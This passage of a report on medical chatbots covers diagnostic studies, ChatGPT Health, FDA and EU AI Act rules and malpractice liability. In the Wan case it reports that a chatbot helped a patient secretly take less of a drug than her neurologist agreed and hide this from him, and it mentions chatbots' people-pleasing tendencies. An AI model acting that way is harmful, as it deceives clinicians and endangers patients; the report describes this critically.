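The case shows that a chatbot can find a possibility worth pursuing in a record too long for most doctors to read. Her admission to the trial gives the new diagnosis some support, since trials normally check that volunteers have the condition being studied, but it isn't proof.

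One success cannot show how often chatbots get such cases right. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot to reconsider a diagnosis, and it finds a real mistake for one in 1,000 of them. That would produce 1,000 true stories like Gleason's, even if the chatbot also misled 100,000 of the others. Newspapers are less likely to report on someone who went to a pointless appointment. An expert quoted by The Daily Beast saw promise in an earlier case, in which a mother used ChatGPT to help find her son's diagnosis, but did not think it was evidence that ChatGPT was ready for the clinic.

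### The Oxford study

A randomised study led by the University of Oxford gives a better idea of what people usually achieve with a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

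Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions the condition while chatting with a participant | About 69% |
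| Participant includes it in the final answer | Under 34.5% in every chatbot group |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. The Spokesman-Review reported that the chatbots identified conditions only 34% of the time, but that was roughly the score of the people using them.

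Some of the loss occurred because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording also mattered. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes two participants with the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One typed "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital, while the other typed "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

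But the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were relevant. Participants' final answers included conditions that were relevant 38.7% of the time, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Like the doctor in the rural clinic, they had several plausible answers and little basis for choosing between them.

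The data are from autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge can't explain much of the failure to name a condition, since the old models managed it 94.9% of the time. Newer models could help more with the choice of action, where the old ones were weak, and might ask better questions. The participants were not ill and worked from a script, whereas someone with a real headache can answer questions that the script doesn't cover. The scenarios also involved mostly common conditions, and a chatbot may be more useful for a rare disease that the patient would never have thought to look up.

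The study also gives developers reason to be cautious about testing such systems with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but its results for each scenario did not predict how well real people would do.

### Chatbots connected to medical records

Letting the chatbot read the patient's records should reduce omissions. OpenAI announced such a service in January with *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and opened it to American adults in July. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026), by late November it was available on the web, phones and computers, including to people with free accounts, though OpenAI was still rolling it out. Users can connect records from some US hospital systems and data from their watches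 and phones. The chatbot can compare a new blood test with old ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment, but it cannot alter a provider's records.

A connected record would have helped with the old liver tests of the woman with the tremor. It could not supply a symptom she had never mentioned to anyone, and it would also pass on to the assistant any old mistaken diagnosis it contained. It would not solve the larger problem in the Oxford study either, because people there did not know which suggestion to believe.

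OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is intended to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. The Russian-language article *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 doctors rated over 600,000 of its answers during two years of development, but that OpenAI had published no data on outcomes for patients who used it. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes an outside test of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. They collected 960 responses to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and compared the advice on urgency with the judgement of three doctors. They found significant limitations in how ChatGPT Health directed people with acute problems to the right level of care.

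### A conclusion without its history

Suppose the woman with the tremor had asked a chatbot herself and brought her doctor a page that named Wilson's disease. The doctor would not know from the page what she had typed, what she had left out or what the chatbot had suggested first. Some participants in the Oxford study asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be due to stress. The page would be much weaker evidence if she had asked "could this be Wilson's disease?" than if she had asked "what could this be?", and it might look the same either way.

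She might also have asked more than once. If a chatbot has a 10% chance of naming Wilson's disease each time someone describes a set of symptoms, and she starts ten new conversations, the chance that it comes up at least once is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The doctor would see only the conversation that the patient found most convincing. This can happen even if the patient isn't trying to deceive anyone, because worried people naturally reword a question when the first answer doesn't satisfy them.

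The doctor could ask to see the whole conversation, but it may be too long to read. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy* describes how she and the chatbot wrote a message asking her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, for a different antidepressant. He agreed to the change but could not understand why she wanted such a low dose, which he thought was unlikely to help. The chatbot then helped her plan to agree to his dose but secretly take less. Poolos said he had not known ChatGPT was involved in the messages.

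In January 2026 Wan used ChatGPT to plan how to come off the epilepsy drug that controlled her seizures, because she thought it was slowing her speech and she had job interviews ahead. Poolos said he would never have agreed to this. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days*, a medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents are suing OpenAI, but no court has found that the chatbot caused her death. OpenAI said that she had used GPT-4o, an older model since removed from the app, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

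Like Gleason's success, this is a single case, so we can't tell from it how often such things happen. But it shows how little a doctor may learn from a patient's message. Poolos's only clue was a dose that made no medical sense. Asking the patient what she hoped to achieve with that dose might have revealed more than asking whether she used AI.

### Accept, test, refer or decline

A doctor can respond to the page about Wilson's disease in four ways. The fastest is to accept it and prescribe penicillamine. If the chatbot is right, treatment starts weeks earlier. If it is wrong, the woman takes a toxic drug while the real cause of her tremor goes untreated.

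Accepting a chatbot's suggestion is much more reasonable when the treatment is mild. In *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), the patient advocate Hugo Campos describes using several chatbots when his elderly father developed an itchy rash and the first available dermatology appointment was months away. The chatbots suggested a link with his father's kidney disease, and the resulting plan included moisturiser, cooler showers, a steroid cream and changes to his diet. Campos also emailed medical professionals to check the suggestions. The rash improved greatly within ten days, but this does not confirm the link with kidney disease, because moisturiser and steroid cream help with many rashes.

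Testing is safer for Wilson's disease, but its value depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of people without the disease. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

| Per 1,000 patients tested | If 2% have the disease | If 20% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 18 | 180 |
| False positive results | 49 | 40 |
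| Chance that a positive result is right | 27% | 82% |
| Cases missed | 2 | 20 |

If the doctor tests everyone who arrives with a chatbot's suggestion of a rare disease, most of the positive results may be false, and each will lead to more tests and more worry. This woman is a much better candidate for testing because she is 24 and has a tremor, slurred speech and abnormal liver tests. Those facts would justify a urine copper test without the chatbot's suggestion, though the suggestion prompted the doctor to consider it.

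A doctor who cannot interpret the results would naturally ask the specialist, but the woman would wait about three weeks for a reply. Extra referrals also lengthen the wait for other patients. If a specialist who is already fully booked sees 20 new patients a week, five extra referrals a week would add 13 weeks to the queue within a year. There is little evidence yet that chatbots cause such an increase. Bean and colleagues found that people tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a chatbot. The doctor should send the specialist the history, examination and test results, and mention the chatbot only briefly, because the specialist may otherwise also start from the chatbot's answer.

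Declining a suggestion is the least work for the clinic and will often be right, because a doctor can rule out many suggestions with a question or a quick examination. But if Gleason's new diagnosis is correct, a doctor who dismissed the idea would have left her with the wrong one. A refusal can also lead a patient to stop mentioning what the chatbot said. It does less harm if the doctor explains which finding does not fit and what would change their mind, such as a new symptom or a worse blood test.

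Testing is clearly the best of the four options for the woman with the tremor, because the first tests carry almost no risk and the disease gets worse without treatment.

### A third party in the consultation

A series in The BMJ calls this new arrangement "triadic care", in which the patient, the clinician and AI all shape the consultation. According to BMJ Group's summary of one article in the series, David Navarro and colleagues think the doctor's job is shifting from knowing the answers to helping patients interpret what AI has produced. Campos and colleagues also describe a three-way relationship, in which a language model can be a facilitator that helps the patient and doctor talk to each other, or an interrupter that replaces some of that talk.

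Several patients describe the first kind. A cancer patient named Rosen told Michigan Public (2026) that his oncologist no longer has to explain his scans, so his appointments have become "much more of an action-planning session". In Axios' *After a near-death experience, ChatGPT gave me closure my doctors didn't* (2026), a reporter describes uploading 820 pages of records to find out why she had nearly bled to death three times after giving birth. She felt that ChatGPT explained it better than a dozen human providers had. A promotional story from OpenAI describes a father, Ben, who transcribes his son Jack's appointments and uses a custom chatbot to recall what the doctors decided. The family and the doctors chose to monitor Jack's tumour and agreed on what would make them act.

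All of these people were able and willing to organise large amounts of medical information, and OpenAI had a reason to choose Ben. Still, their accounts fit the Boston study, in which clinicians said patients arrived with their thoughts in order. An explanation that relieves a patient can be wrong, but the doctor has a chance to correct it if the patient brings it to the next appointment.

The opposite worry is that the doctor ends up just approving or disputing an AI's diagnosis. If a doctor spends four minutes of a ten-minute appointment explaining why a chatbot's diagnosis does not fit, only six remain to find the right one. The patient may also mistake honest disagreement for defensiveness. Wan already distrusted her doctors, and ChatGPT told her that doctors' recommendations often stem from "risk aversion". After that, a warning from Poolos could have seemed to confirm the claim.

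However, a diagnosis does not determine the treatment, so the doctor has much more to do than sign. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, the physician Andrew Parsons compares two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the cancer does, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons argues that the doctor can help because she knows each man and what he values.

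That is a good argument for having a regular doctor, but many patients do not have one. The doctor in the rural clinic may never have met the woman with the tremor. A patient can tell a chatbot about their fears at great length, and Wan's conversations probably contained far more about her life than her neurologist could have known. She lacked someone who would weigh those fears against the danger of a seizure and tell her no.

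Patients' attitudes to doctors who use AI also matter, since a doctor may check the patient's chatbot with another one. Campos and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which six in ten Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI. Many of them had probably never used a chatbot for medical advice, so opinions may have changed since. Campos and colleagues also cite an experiment outside medicine in which people judged a conversation partner as less cooperative if they thought the partner was using AI-written replies, but more cooperative if AI had written the replies without their knowing.

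If patients and doctors react in the same way, both have a reason to hide their use of AI. This would be bad because each would be responding to advice without knowing its source. Campos and colleagues describe a patient who had been exchanging friendly messages with her clinic's chatbot, "Jennifer," and asked to say hello to Jennifer when she got to the clinic.

### Who pays for the assistant

Doctors' duty of loyalty requires them to put a patient's health ahead of their own income and the wishes of whoever pays them. They do not always manage this. Campos and colleagues point out that American managed care has long expected doctors both to protect patients and to contain costs. But doctors can tell a patient when they think an insurer is wrong, and they can lose their licence for betraying a patient.

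Agreeable answers may keep people using a chatbot, which benefits its developer. Monica Agrawal, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, told The Spokesman-Review that chatbots' "people-pleasing impulses" can be even more dangerous in medicine. Wan's chatbot was loyal to her in a narrow sense, since it helped her do what she wanted and hide it from people who would object, whereas a loyal doctor would have refused to help.

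Patient data creates another conflict. OpenAI says it does not use connected health records to train its base models or target advertising. But it may use conversations that mention those records to improve its models unless users turn off a setting. ChatGPT Health does not come with the contract that American privacy law requires when a company handles records for a hospital or insurer, and OpenAI says the service is not suitable for clinical use.

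An insurer has a more direct interest in the advice because it pays for the tests and treatment. Mehmet Oz, who runs the US agency responsible for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, said in March 2026 that officials were in talks to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year. Medicare's interests often match those of the people it covers, since preventing a stroke is cheaper than treating one and patients also benefit from avoiding a useless scan. Their interests can conflict when care that would help is expensive. If an assistant never mentions a costly treatment, the patient has no refusal to appeal against.

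Patients also use chatbots in disputes with insurers. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT to deal with bills and denied claims. An insurer's own assistant probably wouldn't help as much with an appeal.

A clinic that supplies the assistant might want shorter visits, more billable procedures or fewer patients who go elsewhere. The doctor's loyalty to the patient is also at risk. Campos and colleagues fear that health systems could require clinicians to follow an algorithm's recommendation even when the clinicians think it is wrong for the patient. They raise this as a possibility and report no cases.

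OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to patients, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, advertises clinical answers and software agents to health providers. If the woman's chatbot and the doctor's assistant both suggest Wilson's disease, the doctor may take this as a second opinion, even though both answers may come from the same company's model.

Outsiders could test assistants for bias without knowing how they work. They could give the same few hundred written cases to an insurer's assistant, a clinic's and an independent one, and compare how often each recommends a specialist, a costly drug or an appeal. Doctors would still have to judge which recommendations were right, since the assistant that recommends the most care may not be the one that best serves the patient.

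## Law on a clinician who approves advice they cannot check

When the woman's chatbot and the clinic's assistant both suggest Wilson's disease, the doctor still decides what to prescribe, and the law generally treats that decision as the doctor's own. American law also relies on doctors' judgement when it lets developers sell some diagnostic software without the FDA's permission, provided that a clinician can check the software's advice.

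### The American independent-review test

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a trace of the heart's electrical activity.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
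- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links this change to the Trump administration's emphasis on deregulation. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees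 no fundamental shift and notes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

If the rural clinic were in the United States, its assistant would probably meet the first two conditions, because it uses typed symptoms and old blood results. It would become a device if the nurse photographed the woman's eye and the assistant analyzed the photo for copper rings. The ranked list of diagnoses should meet the third condition even if only the nurse reads it, because the FDA counts nurses as health professionals.

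The FDA's new leniency is less certain to cover the treatment plan, because the plan names only penicillamine and Wilson's disease has other appropriate treatments, including trientine and zinc. The developer could solve this by listing all three drugs, but a doctor who has never prescribed any of them would then have to choose.

### What counts as being able to review

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. For the woman with the tremor, a good display would show her findings beside published criteria for Wilson's disease and flag that nobody had measured her copper or asked about her siblings, so the doctor could act on those gaps the same morning.

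However, the doctor would then be checking whether the diagnosis fits the criteria, not how the assistant reached it. The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. A language model can easily write an explanation of this, but the faithfulness tests described earlier give good reason to doubt that it is true. None of the four conditions expressly requires a developer to show that the explanation is true.

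The FDA could apply the test strictly, judging by one of its examples of software that fails. The hypothetical product lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer has disclosed that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but has not properly explained which items in the record the software considers or which of them most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would treat the product as a device. Many assistants built on language models might also fail, because their developers often cannot say which facts produced a given answer.

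The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review it and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. But clinicians can be short of time even when there is no emergency, as they often are at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA expects the intended user to have "sufficient time and training". Software can therefore be exempt because its developer intended it for such a user, even if the doctor who uses it has too little of both.

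The test is sensible because, when clinicians cannot check a product's advice, the FDA can examine evidence of how often the product is right, as it did with IDx-DR. But a developer may be able to avoid that examination by supplying documents. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally ask them to show that clinicians catch errors. A developer could measure this by planting wrong recommendations, as Qazi's group did in Pakistan, and counting how many the intended users reject. Jabbour's experiment suggested that explanations alone may not be enough for clinicians to catch errors.

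### Software that advises patients

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their carers. Software that suggests Wilson's disease could therefore be exempt when it shows the suggestion to the nurse, but count as a device when it shows the same suggestion to the woman on her phone. This is reasonable, because no professional reviews the advice before she sees it.

In practice, the FDA does not review every such product. Under other policies, it leaves some low-risk software alone, and a product's legal status depends heavily on the use its maker intends. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but a user who describes a tremor and slurred speech will presumably still want to know the possible causes. Utah's waivers cover only state rules, so they do not settle whether Doctronic's chatbot needs the FDA's permission.

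### The European duty to oversee

The EU regulates diagnostic software even when a doctor can review its output. Under EU medical device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an outside body. If the software uses AI and needs such an assessment, the AI Act of 2024 classes it as high-risk and also requires human oversight.

Article 14 of the Act deals with the design of the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the developer must enable the person overseeing it to:

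- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The rural doctor can easily override or stop the assistant by not prescribing penicillamine, but knowing when to do so is difficult. Article 14 requires less here than the American test does, because the doctor must understand the system's general abilities and limits but need not be able to review the basis of each recommendation. A clear statement that the assistant often confuses Wilson's disease with other liver disorders might be enough, and would be more useful to the doctor than a long explanation of doubtful accuracy.

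Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, here the clinic. The clinic must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

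It is unclear whether "competence" means knowledge of the software or of the disease. If it means the disease, a clinic whose only doctor has never treated Wilson's could not lawfully use the assistant for that disease, even though the assistant might help most with rare conditions. The Act's preamble emphasises AI literacy, which suggests that knowledge of the software is enough. The word "support" may be more useful to doctors, because a doctor who has to approve an AI-written plan every few minutes could argue that the clinic has not provided it.

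These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the law firm Freshfields confirms that this date covers AI in medical devices. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

Even then, the rules will not apply to many products. A system already on the market must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An eye-screening program that stays the same for years could remain outside the rules. A chat assistant is more likely to be covered, because its developer will probably want to replace the underlying model. The European Commission can also lift requirements where device law already gives equal protection. According to Taylor Wessing's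 *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for these products. Article 14 may therefore never apply to diagnostic assistants exactly as it is now written.

### Four ways it can turn out

Neither the FDA's test nor the AI Act determines who compensates an injured patient. In most legal systems, a patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and courts rely heavily on evidence from other doctors to establish it. In England, a doctor usually has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view stands up to logical analysis.

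For the woman with the tremor, there are four possibilities:

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| She has Wilson's disease | Treatment starts early, but penicillamine may still harm her | The disease progresses, and the correct diagnosis is in her record |
| She does not have it | She takes a toxic drug and the real cause goes untreated | The assistant causes no harm, but the doctor must still find the real cause |

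If the doctor follows correct advice and the patient recovers, nobody has a reason to sue. But suppose the doctor starts penicillamine before any copper tests, and the patient's speech gets permanently worse, which is a known risk of the drug. Even though the diagnosis was right, her lawyer can argue that a careful general doctor would have waited for the tests or asked the specialist. Under the standard of care, a court can penalise a doctor for departing from usual practice because it judges what the doctor had grounds to do at the time, and a correct answer from software may not be sufficient grounds.

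A doctor who followed wrong advice has a weak defence. Saying that the assistant recommended it is no better than saying that a specialist did, since the doctor signed the prescription. Evidence that careful colleagues also rely on the assistant in such cases would be a stronger defence. Following the assistant will become usual practice if enough of them come to rely on it.

Rejecting correct advice is harder to judge. Many general doctors never see a case of Wilson's disease, and one who missed it without the assistant might well have met the standard of care. With the assistant, the woman's record shows that it suggested Wilson's, the date it did so, and that the doctor dismissed the suggestion. The doctor knows no more about the disease than before, but now has to explain why they did not order a urine test.

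In a 2019 JAMA article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through a larger set of such cases. They concluded that the law at the time encouraged doctors to use AI to confirm usual care and to ignore it when it recommended something different. This is safest for the doctor, but it wastes most of the value of an assistant that is better than usual care.

### What mock jurors decided

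Jurors may not apply the law as scholars expect. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors most favorably for giving the standard dose on the AI's advice. Giving the standard dose when the AI had recommended an unusual one offered no similar protection. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* quotes the researchers' conclusion that potential jurors were "surprisingly favorable" to doctors' use of AI.

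A larger effect appeared when the AI was right and the doctor overruled it. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had found the abnormality or had also missed it, and some of these also saw the AI's error rate. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports 1,334 participants and gives most of the exact results. The other exact results come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

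| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI found it | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and participants saw that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. When an AI had correctly found the bleed, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the difference from having no AI was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. The results for lung cancer followed the same pattern, with 78.7% of participants blaming the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer and 63.5% when it had not.

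The error rates matter because participants may otherwise have assumed the AI was nearly always right. If half of its alarms are false, a radiologist has a good reason to overrule some of them. A health provider that records false alarms can therefore help its doctors in court, and can also find faults in the software.

The same research group then tested whether it matters how the doctor uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the results, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI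 had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty to the patient, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

Participants seem to have rewarded effort, since the second reading did not help the patient. A second reading might still be a good habit, for the reasons given earlier for having doctors commit to a diagnosis first, but it takes time. In the rural clinic, the doctor could write down their own diagnosis before opening the assistant's, which would take a minute and might protect them in court.

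Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that doctors will stop disagreeing with AI because it is too risky for them, and that patients will have unnecessary scans and anxiety as a result. For this woman, the same fear would do some good by pushing the doctor towards an inexpensive urine test, but it would do harm if it also led the doctor to prescribe penicillamine. The results also suggest that if jurors go easier on a doctor when the AI has missed the disease too, a doctor with a vague suspicion has less reason to look further after the software finds nothing.

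All these participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do. The radiologists in these experiments had the expertise to read the scan themselves. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors would judge a general doctor who overruled an AI on a disease the doctor had never seen. Jurors might be more forgiving, or they might ask why a doctor who knew so little had overruled the AI.

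### The clinic's share

A health provider is normally liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an assistant without testing it on local patients, using it on people the developer excluded, or ignoring staff who report the same mistake every week. A provider that gives a doctor four minutes to review each plan and relies on that review as its main safeguard could face a similar claim. Article 26 may eventually help European patients, because a court could use it as a guide to what a careful clinic does.

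Liability also depends on the contract with the developer. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, the legal scholar who commented on Utah's pilot, warned that developers may use licence terms to shift liability to the hospitals that buy their software. They advise hospitals to bargain over those terms. A large hospital group can do that, but a clinic with one doctor will probably have to accept the developer's terms.

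### Suing the developer

In the United States, a patient can usually sue the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. This rule has been hard to apply to software because courts have often treated software as information or a service, but that may be changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide. A developer whose assistant works through a doctor has a better defence than one in such cases, where people used a chatbot on their own.

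American courts generally let the maker of a prescription drug meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can weigh the risk for each person. The developer of a diagnostic assistant could argue that the same rule should apply to its software. If the software was exempt from FDA review on the grounds that a doctor can check its advice, the developer could use the same grounds to blame the doctor for not checking it, even if the doctor could not actually have done so.

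In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient can show that a defect is likely.

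If a product defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer could not cut the woman's compensation by showing that her doctor should have noticed the error, though it might be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or the clinic under national law.

The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and one wrong diagnosis does not prove that. People are entitled to expect a reasonable level of safety, and no diagnostician is always right. If the developer had stated clearly that the assistant's first diagnosis is wrong for one patient in ten, it could argue that she was one of those patients. Her case would be much stronger if the developer knew that the assistant repeatedly made errors with Wilson's disease and did nothing about it.

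A product is also presumed defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement. Because of the postponement, however, a patient injured by an assistant sold in 2027 probably could not use a breach of Article 14 to establish that presumption. She would have to rely on device law.

The details will vary between countries, since each member state has to pass its own law to carry out the directive. The directive allows them to hold developers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, and some may do so. It does not cover claims that a doctor or clinic was careless. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

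### Elish's crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person nominally in charge of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technological system.

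One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the operators took much of the blame. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An assistant's written reasoning could mislead a doctor in a similar way if it describes sensible steps that the model did not use to reach the diagnosis.

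The doctor in the rural clinic fits Elish's description well because they have little control over the software or the workload and know too little about Wilson's disease to judge the answer. Utah's prescribers of record may fit it even better in the later stages of the pilots, although Doctronic shares its doctors' liability.

Elish argues from a small number of accidents, so her work shows how this can happen but not how often. The juror experiments support her only in part. Participants judged radiologists harshly for overruling a correct AI, but those radiologists had real control because they could look at the scan. When the AI also failed, participants did not blame the radiologist more.

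There is also a good case for holding a clinician responsible. A named doctor with insurance gives an injured patient a person to complain to and a fund to claim from, without having to prove how a language model works. The risk of losing a licence gives the doctor a reason to read the advice carefully and to refuse software that seems unsafe. Malpractice insurers can charge more when clinics use a bad product, which puts more pressure on clinics than any single patient could. If no clinician were responsible, the patient might have to pursue a distant company whose terms of service disclaim all liability.

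The patient should be able to claim from the doctor, but the doctor need not bear the final cost. Suppose 2,000 doctors use an assistant for a million patients a year, and its errors seriously injure 100 of them at an average cost of $500,000. Each doctor would see one such injury about every 20 years and could learn very little from it. The developer could see all 100 every year and look for what they had in common. If it had to pay for them, it would have a reason to spend up to $50 million a year to prevent them. If the doctors paid, each would pay an average of $25,000 a year, and the cheapest way to avoid that might be to stop using the assistant or to order tests for everyone.

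The doctors should still pay for mistakes they could have prevented. If the transcript showed that the woman was allergic to a drug and the doctor approved it anyway, the doctor was better placed than the developer to prevent that error.

### Proposals for sharing liability

The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for it, as the maker of IDx-DR has done, and should carry insurance. This is easy to justify when no clinician at the site can read the image. It is harder to extend to an open-ended assistant, because the developer cannot easily define the assistant's limits and can always blame the doctor who approved the answer. Insurance is needed because a developer's promise to pay is worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

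Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would have opposite effects on AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI for a client. In return, developers would have to publish how the model works and document its known failures, and they would lose the protection if they had been reckless. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court.

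The RISE Act makes sense if professionals can use those documents to catch errors. In the rural clinic, it would leave the doctor responsible for a mistake they had almost no chance of spotting. The AI LEAD Act would give developers a stronger reason to find such mistakes themselves, but it could make them reluctant to offer help with rare and dangerous diseases, where errors are most likely and doctors most need advice.

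Legal scholars have suggested several other arrangements. One would protect doctors who use a properly tested assistant within its approved limits and record why they accepted or rejected its advice. This would reduce the fear that Baird describes, though doctors might learn to write the same standard reason in every record. Another would make the health provider liable instead of the doctor. Providers choose the software and set the workload, so they can fix problems that individual doctors can't.

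A compensation fund, financed by a charge on each AI consultation, could pay injured patients quickly and spare them a dispute over whether the model or the doctor made the mistake. New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries regardless of fault, and the United States pays for certain vaccine injuries from a small tax on each dose. An AI fund would still have to decide whether the AI's advice caused the injury, which is difficult when the patient was already ill. It would also weaken developers' incentive to improve the software unless those with worse records paid more.

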